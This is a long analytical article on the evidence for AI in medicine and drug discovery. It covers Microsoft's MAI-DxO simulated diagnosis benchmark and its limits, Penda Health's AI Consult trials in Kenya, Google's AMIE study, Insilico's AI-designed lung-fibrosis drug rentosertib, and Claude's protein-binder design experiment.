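字母榜 retells an example from the paper. Over several months, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. With the panel, the system connected the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

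The panel is only part of the reason for the high scores. In the 2025 preprint, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, but the best model, OpenAI's o3, improved only from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement in the new study also comes from stronger underlying models, according to Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), and the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were limited on the emergency cases.

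With the same short prompt and no panel, GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 49.3% of the journal cases, and o3, from 2025, solved 78.6%. Neither model was built for medicine, so general progress in AI carried over to diagnosis, at least on simulated cases. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from training on mathematics and code, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### The physicians

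The physicians in the *Science* study were primary care doctors and general internists, each working alone. Those who could use textbooks and the internet got 36% of the journal cases right, compared with 22% for those without reference materials, according to 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

The preprint had tested physicians only without such help. Its 21 participants practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions into a chat window and were asked to finish as many cases as they could, spending about 12 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues told them not to use language models. They also ruled out search engines, partly because the original cases are online. The physicians averaged 20%, and the best of them reached 41%. Using that average, King and Nori (2025) said in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*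 that MAI-DxO scored up to 85% and was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians.

By 2026 the AI's reported lead over physicians had shrunk from "more than four times" their score to "more than twice", mainly because physicians in the new study could look things up. The AI's score on the journal cases had hardly changed. The new study also added the emergency cases and newer models, and Microsoft released the code so that others can run the test.

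No specialists took part, although a specialist or a team would normally handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master them all, and ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team instead. Comparing it with the teams that originally diagnosed these cases would be unfair to the AI. Every published case comes with a diagnosis that doctors eventually reached, with more time and with colleagues to consult, and a case that nobody solved would make a poor teaching case, so those teams would score close to 100% by construction. But MAI-DxO's lead over a lone generalist doesn't show that it would beat a good hospital.

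The emergency cases are a fairer sample of hospital medicine. They come from MIMIC, a database of hospital records with patients' identities removed. The physicians did better on them than on the journal cases and the AI did slightly worse, which cut the AI's lead from 47 percentage points to 33. The lead is still large, so the AI's advantage probably doesn't come only from knowing rare diseases.

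The models may also have scored high because they had seen the published cases during training. To test for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older ones. The same 56 cases would be a weaker check on later models, whose training data may include them.

### What the simulation leaves out

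The exercise turns diagnosis into a software-bound task. Doctors have already examined the patient, run the tests and written up the results. The answer is known, and the simulated patient replies at once in clear language. In 2025, running the model on one case cost about 15 cents, or about $46 for all 304. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) includes instructions that let users hand the whole test to an AI coding agent with a one-line request. Automatic grading also makes the task verifiable, much like a programming problem, although the grader can compare an answer only with the hospital's conclusion.

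The simulations leave out the physical examination. A player can ask what an examination found, but somebody else has already felt the abdomen, listened to the heart and decided what was worth recording. Scans and biopsies also arrive as written findings. If a doctor misses a faint heart murmur, it won't be in the notes, and a system that depends on those notes cannot detect it.

Real patients also leave things out or get them wrong. In one of the preprint's cases, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked whether he had, the simulated patient said yes, and a test confirmed the diagnosis. On its own, o3 never asked. But a real patient in that condition might be confused or might deny it, whereas the Gatekeeper answers from a report written after the hospital had established the truth.

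Test results have a similar problem. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents a missing result, and the result has to be consistent with the case, so it will probably be positive whenever the patient has the disease. Real tests sometimes miss a disease. If a test misses one sick patient in ten, a doctor has to keep the disease in mind after a negative result. The exercise gives players little practice at doubting results in this way.

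The exercise also has no follow-up, because the case ends when the player commits to one diagnosis. Doctors can start a treatment, ask the patient to come back in a week and change their minds if it hasn't worked. For many minor complaints, waiting is the most useful test. The exercise also leaves out the delay before results arrive and the risk and discomfort of procedures.

The most important omission may be people with nothing seriously wrong. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases probably don't fill this gap, because the database covers people ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

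The share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose a test detects 95% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. If half of the patients have the disease, 95% of the positive results are correct. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has it, 10,000 patients produce 95 correct positives and 495 false ones, so 16% of positives are correct. A system that is good at finding rare diseases among very sick people could do harm in that clinic if it looked for them as readily.

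*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reviews comparisons of AI with physicians and finds that most use simulated or neatly structured cases, which do not establish that the systems are safe or effective with real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one exception, an April study that included actual emergency department cases. Microsoft plans to try its system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

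### The cost of tests

Microsoft says that MAI-DxO is both cheaper and more accurate than physicians. But in another study of 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*).

The preprint's figures suggest how both results could be right. The table gives accuracy and the average bill per case. The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems worked on all 304, so the ratios in the last column are approximate.

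| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case | Cost relative to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 | 1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | 0.9 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 2.6 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 0.8 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 1.6 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 2.4 |

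On its own, o3 was accurate but expensive, at 2.6 times the physicians' cost, not far from Xi's 3.2. MAI-DxO was cheaper than the physicians only when it had a budget and could cancel a test after seeing the price. Its most accurate version cost more than twice as much as the physicians. So a language model doesn't seem to order tests sparingly by default, but it can with the right instructions, and in this exercise it lost little accuracy by doing so.

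In the hand sanitizer case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the answer wrong. MAI-DxO spent $795 because it asked a question that made the expensive tests unnecessary. The bottleneck rule doesn't account for this kind of gain.

Neither study's cost figures measure what a health system would end up paying. The physicians' costs in the preprint were low partly because they stopped early with the wrong answer four times out of five. A real patient would have gone on to a specialist and more tests, and the preprint doesn't count those costs, so MAI-DxO may save more than its figures suggest. But an unnecessary test on a healthy person can also lead to further tests, and the preprint has no healthy patients on whom to measure that cost. Xi's figure includes referrals, which players in Microsoft's exercise cannot make, but we cannot tell from a ratio of costs whether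 the extra tests and referrals found anything that the physicians had missed.

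## AI advice in working clinics

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted one of the first randomised trials to measure whether AI advice helps real patients. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, checked clinicians' notes as they typed and gave them advice. The notes and treatment plans improved, but the trial found no clear difference in how often treatment failed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

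### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship, and often has no specialist to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built into the electronic record that officers fill in during a visit. When an officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may click. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer may ignore any of the advice.

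NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool pointed to his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Unlike in Microsoft's simulated cases, somebody had to measure the boy's heart rate before the model could flag it, and Njeri had to recognise the sound.

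### The 2025 quality study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom's team, from Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits. They had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, and 32% fewer errors in taking histories and examining patients than those without it.

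Errors were very common in both groups. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and in about half of visits with it. For diagnostic errors, the rates were about 35% without the tool and 29% with it. Judging errors from a written record is difficult, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

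The gains depended on coaching. In the first month, officers with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as officers without it would have done. Treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, which could be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues in each clinic to help, and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it.

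The raters saw only the records, so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking rather than care. By the end, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. But the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which is harder to explain by better note-taking. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

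### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which began four days after the quality study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, died, or suffered a lapse in care such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

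Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Yet the main analysis favours AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77. Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer failures with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% fewer failures to 8% more.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because officers with AI and officers without it saw patients at a different mix of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the trial's patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman regardless of who is on duty, the AI group starts at a disadvantage. The analysis corrects for this by allowing each clinic its own underlying failure rate.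 An invented example with similar numbers of patients shows how this correction can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group has a lower failure rate in each clinic but a higher one overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. The real analysis also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures has less influence on the result.

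Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so outsiders cannot confirm that this is what happened. They report that the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes that agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Adjusting was right, given how unevenly the groups were spread. But the benefit is still unproven, because it appears only after adjustment and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

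### Rare failures and large trials

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice on a screen. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% requires about 17,300, mainly because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The trial allowed for this with a factor of 1.5, which raises the second figure to about 26,000 per group.

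The trial had fewer than 4,700 patients in each group. By the same formula, if AI Consult prevented a fifth of failures, a trial of this size had little more than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Agweyu's team estimate the effect at five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. GPT-4o cost four cents a patient, so if there were five fewer failures per thousand, each failure prevented would cost only about $8, excluding the cost of building and running the software around it.

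Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but are rarer still. They affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other, too few to compare. Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the trial who works at PATH, its nonprofit sponsor, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be out of date by then.

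Better decisions may also have little effect on outcomes within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up with little medical help. Penda's figures are consistent with this. Raters in the quality study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most errors evidently caused no harm that showed up within 14 days, though some may cause harm later. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, the baby might have shown no sign of treatment failure for two weeks.

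Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the quality study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and went looking for one. If a trial counts return visits as failures, a tool could therefore score worse because it discourages bad prescriptions.

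### What improved in the trial

A panel of six family physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's records. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. However, the software lets officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel was partly rating GPT-4o's writing.

Measures closer to the care itself hardly changed. Agweyu's team found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents a patient, more than the model cost, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs. Patient satisfaction and the median visit length, 11 minutes, were the same in both groups.

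The trial may understate what AI Consult can do. Unlike the main part of the quality study, it added no incentives for officers to follow the advice. Many officers in the control group had probably used the tool before, since Penda introduced a first version in February 2024. They may have learned from it: in the quality study, officers' first attempts triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, which suggests that the alerts teach them something. Officers in the same clinic could also pick up habits from each other. Both effects would shrink the difference between the groups.

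### Harmful advice and ignored advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate safety review of the first version, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice actively harmful in 7.8% of encounters, most often because it recommended the wrong drug or left out an important possible diagnosis. Safety concerns were more common in the officers' own first notes, occurring in 37% of cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

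Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

In 62% of encounters, officers changed nothing in their notes after reading the advice. Harmful advice ended up in the final record 58% of the time, but officers acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk. This gap may partly exist because harmful advice was often easier to follow. Agweyu and colleagues report that many of the most serious cases were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, but must change the notes to follow advice that corrects a mistake. In absolute numbers, the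 tool reduced a risk in 118 encounters, and harmful advice entered the record in 67.

The second version's advice appeared safer in the trial, although the two reviews sampled different things. The trial's panel examined 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their decision to follow or disregard it was justified only 28% of the time.

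### Whether a newer model would do better

By the time the trial appeared in print, GPT-4o was several generations old. It had done far worse than o3, a 2025 model, on Microsoft's hardest simulated cases. Agweyu's team describes its results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A newer model would very likely give better advice and might raise fewer pointless alerts, which could make officers more willing to act on the rest. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time, though rarely wrong.

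But other things limited the tool more than the quality of its alerts. If the panel already considered 92% of the red-alert advice sound, making all of it sound would increase the amount of sound advice by less than a tenth. Doubling the share of advice that officers fully follow could help much more. A better model would also still have only the information the officer had typed.

This reasoning doesn't account for problems that GPT-4o missed and a stronger model might catch, because the panel looked only at alerts the model had raised. In the quality study, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course when an officer misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, when another prescribed an unsafe drug in early pregnancy, and when a third overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection.

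The speed of the advice also matters. Penda found that if advice arrived late, the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward. Korom's team therefore considered a quick reply more important than the extra ability of models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may offer both, but another trial would be needed to measure how much that would help patients.

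AI could also interview patients before a visit. Google tried this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with AMIE, a medical chatbot built on its Gemini 2.5 models. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their problem to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat and could stop it, but never had to.

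AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and ranked it first for 55. Physicians who compared the plans without knowing who had made them rated AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of meeting the patients and being able to read AMIE's transcript first, while AMIE had only its conversation with the patient.

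The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether patients did better because of AMIE. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for just over half of the patients. The patients were also easier than average to interview by computer. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients for pregnancy, mental health problems or being unable to use a device other than a phone. When AMIE's replies became too slow halfway through, the team switched to a faster but slightly weaker version of Gemini, a trade-off between ability and speed that Penda also made.

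### Other trials in primary care

Two systematic reviews published in October 2026 suggest that Penda's results are typical. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI tools in routine use, published up to the end of 2025. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In one, on muscle and joint pain, patients who received usual care did better on a measure of how well they could function. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), which searched up to June 2025, found 11 studies, all from high-income countries. The tools improved clinicians' work more consistently than patients' health, and researchers had planned in advance to measure safety in only two of the studies.

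Four of the studies appear in both reviews, so the reviews do not independently confirm each other. They also provide little evidence about today's chatbots. None of the ten tools that Jain and colleagues assessed was a large language model, and most did one narrow job, such as analyzing skin photographs or predicting who would fall. Naye and colleagues judged every study they included to have a high risk of bias or worse.

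The clearest positive result in these reviews comes from such a narrow tool. In a randomised trial, AI read routine electrical recordings of the heart to find patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. With the tool, clinicians newly diagnosed this condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without it, a difference of about five per thousand. The tool could find a pattern that clinicians tend to miss and point them to one specific condition, which AI Consult usually cannot do. A similar tool that searched health records for signs of dementia increased diagnoses only when clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients. Additional diagnoses benefit patients only if treatment follows and works.

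### Paperwork and everyday use

AI has an easier task when the job is entirely reading and writing. When patients leave hospital, a doctor summarises their stay, often in a hurry, for whoever treats them next. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports a comparison of 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of Penda's model, with 649 by clinicians at five London sites. Reviewers were 22 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's summaries with few or no edits. They saw a notable risk of harm from missing or wrong information in 26% of the AI's summaries and 45% of the clinicians'.

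An old, cheap model therefore did better than busy doctors at a task done entirely in software. It had the complete record, and success didn't require persuading a patient or changing a treatment. But the reviewers worked from past admissions, so the comparison doesn't show how much time doctors would save on a ward, or whether they would spot the remaining errors. A quarter of the summaries also carried a notable risk of harm, which is too many to send them out unread.

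By drafting notes, AI could save clinicians time and let them see more patients, a benefit that the Penda trial did not measure. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI may matter most for access to care. In a region with about 0.3 physicians for every thousand people, more appointments might do more good than slightly better ones. But AI may not save time overall, since officers in the quality study spent about a quarter longer on each visit with AI than without it.

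Many clinicians in the United States already use AI, without waiting for better trials. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions. OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and they sent it 270 million queries over that time. Just over half of the queries concerned care decisions, especially treatment, and many were about fields outside the user's specialty. Only 13.9% were about diagnosis, the skill that Microsoft's simulated cases test. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the study, said there is still limited information on how this use affects patients.

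## Drug discovery and laboratory biology

A new drug must go through years of laboratory work and trials before doctors can prescribe it. AI has shortened the early part of that process. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to rentosertib, a candidate drug for lung scarring. The company hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years after it found the target.

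### How AI chose the target and designed the drug

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. When Insilico began searching for a treatment, doctors had only two targeted drugs to offer.

Drug developers usually look for a target, such as a protein that drives the disease, and then for a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico used a separate AI system for each job. PandaOmics, which searches for targets, combined data on patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to certain kinds of protein and to new targets that a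 small molecule could plausibly block. With those settings, PandaOmics ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Other scientists had linked TNIK to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

Insilico's chemistry system, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The researchers chose the pocket using crystal structures that others had published, and specified two features a molecule needed to bind there. Chemists made and tested the most promising designs. The early ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly, broke down quickly in liver extracts, and blocked liver enzymes that clear other drugs. Further design work produced rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

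AI and chemists therefore did the 18 months of work together, with people setting up both searches. Drug companies usually allow several years for this stage. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its fastest projects have taken 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

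### Testing rentosertib in patients

The first human trials of rentosertib, in healthy volunteers, ended 30 months after the search for a target began, AJMC reports. In the next trial, phase 2a, 71 patients in China received either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Seventeen received the placebo, and three groups of 18 received 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients could stay on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, which lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

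The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

A difference of 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted, but the groups were very small, with 18 patients in one and 17 in the other. If we assume, for illustration, that individual changes over 12 weeks have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −18 to +256 millilitres, so chance alone could explain the difference. The 60 mg group was also one of three, so there were three chances for a good result to occur by luck.

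The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. The trial will randomly assign 320 patients over 40 to treatment or placebo for 52 weeks, at about 50 hospitals and clinics, and neither patients nor doctors will know who is getting the drug. Proffitt calls the design "surprisingly traditional" for a company so reliant on AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

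### How much time faster discovery saves

The table combines the published durations with Insilico's forecast. The early dates are approximate because the company says only that it identified TNIK at the end of 2019.

| Stage | Ends | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | Mid-2021 | 18 |
| Further laboratory work and phase 1 | Mid-2022 | 12 |
| Phase 2a and preparation for phase 3 | September 2026 | 51 |
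| Recruiting patients for phase 3 | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Application and approval | September 2030 | 9 |
| Total | | 129 |

If Insilico had spent four years on the first stage instead of 18 months, the whole project would take 159 months instead of 129. On that assumption, AI made it 1.23 times faster. Even if a future system could deliver a perfect candidate on the first day, the project would speed up by only another factor of 1.16, because the later stages take 111 of the 129 months.

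Projects with slower laboratory work have more to gain. If design and laboratory work take 4 of a project's 12 years, removing them entirely makes the project 1.5 times faster. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying its model sped up "aspects of the drug design process by around ten times". A tenfold speedup across all four years would cut the project to 8.4 years, making it 1.43 times faster, which is close to the 1.5 limit.

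The longest stage in the table lasted more than four years, but it included a trial that treated each patient for only 12 weeks. Most of the time must have gone on other things, such as recruiting patients, raising money, analysing data and planning the next trial. Some of that is paperwork that AI could speed up. Recruitment for phase 3 will also take more than twice as long as the treatment. Finding patients twice as quickly would save 13 months, nearly as long as Insilico spent on discovery.

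### Whether AI-derived drugs succeed more often

Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a higher success rate could matter more than faster design. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3. Out of 100 drugs that enter trials, 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass it. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate and left the other rates unchanged, 12 to 14 would pass all three phases, though each would take just as long to reach patients.

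Faster design without a better success rate could achieve little. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares phase 2 trials to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. Pearlman also reports that Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who believes in AI, worries about "drug abundance". If AI yields ten times as many candidates but companies can only pay for the same number of trials, most of the extra candidates will wait or never enter a trial, so the surplus helps only if someone can tell which candidates are better.

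There is little evidence so far that AI can do for drug development what it has done for coding and mathematics. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, September 2026) summed up the state of the field with "Rhetoric is no substitute for results." As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI. At least one AI candidate had failed in phase 1 and another in phase 2a.

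The drug nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. People in the industry disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with older physics-based simulations. The term has no agreed definition, so any success rate for "AI drugs" depends on which drugs are included.

The small number of trials is also a problem. Suppose AI raised the phase 2 pass rate from 33% to 50%, a very valuable improvement. Researchers would need results from about 60 AI-derived drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the rate doubled to 66%, they would need about 16. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because a company that picks well-understood targets will have more successes however it designs its molecules. Rentosertib is a more demanding test than most because AI chose an untried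 target as well as designing the molecule.

### Amodei's case for a faster century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects a speedup far greater than 1.5. In an October 2024 essay, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He assumes there will be millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than the best human scientists and can plan experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out. He argues that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that many of them could have been made years earlier. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. A large supply of very skilled researchers might therefore make them ten times as often.

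Amodei accepts that smarter AI doesn't make cells or animals grow faster, and rentosertib shows how strictly this limits drug development. A project ten times faster than Insilico's would have to go from target to approval in 13 months, but phase 3 alone treats each patient for 12 months. Amodei's prediction is more plausible as a claim about the number of discoveries than about the speed of each one. Hundreds of drugs can go through trials at the same time if there are enough patients, clinics and money, and ten years is long enough for at least one full round of trials.

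Trials could also shrink if AI found better drugs. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs whose benefits are small or ambiguous. A drug that worked twice as well as rentosertib's developers expect would need only a quarter as many patients, about 80 instead of 320. At the planned pace, recruitment would take six or seven months instead of 26. But smaller trials are more likely to miss side effects. If half of 320 patients take a drug, there is about a one-in-five chance that a side effect affecting one person in a hundred won't appear. If half of 80 patients take it, the chance is about two in three.

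Better drugs depend largely on better targets. Ren and colleagues point out that a wrong target chosen early often causes a drug to fail years later in phase 2 trials. They checked PandaOmics by training it on data from before a certain date and testing whether it could predict which targets the industry took up afterwards. The test is quick and needs no new experiments, but it measures how well the system predicts drug companies' interest, and companies have been interested in many targets that turned out to be useless.

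Trials could also use surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Lung capacity is already a surrogate, since patients mainly want to live longer and breathe more easily. In phase 2a, rentosertib also lowered several blood proteins associated with scarring. If a blood test at 12 weeks could reliably replace results after a year of treatment, phase 3 would finish about nine months sooner. But showing that the test is reliable takes long trials that measure both the proteins and the later results. Surrogates can mislead badly. In the late 1980s, doctors learned that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks increased deaths.

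AI could help find better surrogate endpoints, and Insilico plans to collect protein data from its phase 3 patients, partly to learn which other diseases rentosertib might treat. But it can collect those data only as fast as the trial runs. Dogum's trade-press article *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* welcomes the new investment in the field but calls it "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

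### Protein design and the laboratory

Amodei's argument also depends on AI doing experiments, or at least directing them. Clark expects AI-run laboratory equipment to speed up work on batteries and fuel cells as well as biology. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 that tested a general-purpose model on the design part of such work. Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding in this way. Designing a new binder used to take protein engineers months per target, and with recent specialised software it still takes experts days or weeks.

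The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude was given a long prompt, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time for the task. It had 48 hours to use the chip time, which is enough to run 260 chips throughout. Claude decided where on each target the proteins should bind, ran existing open-source design programs and screened the results. It beat human experts on some targets.

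Outside companies then made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. The Next Web reports a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, so most of the proteins they make don't work. If design once took 60 days and testing 21, cutting design to two days makes the whole cycle 3.5 times faster. That is a much larger gain than for a drug, because the cycle doesn't include treating patients. But testing now takes 21 of the remaining 23 days, so even faster design could save at most two more.

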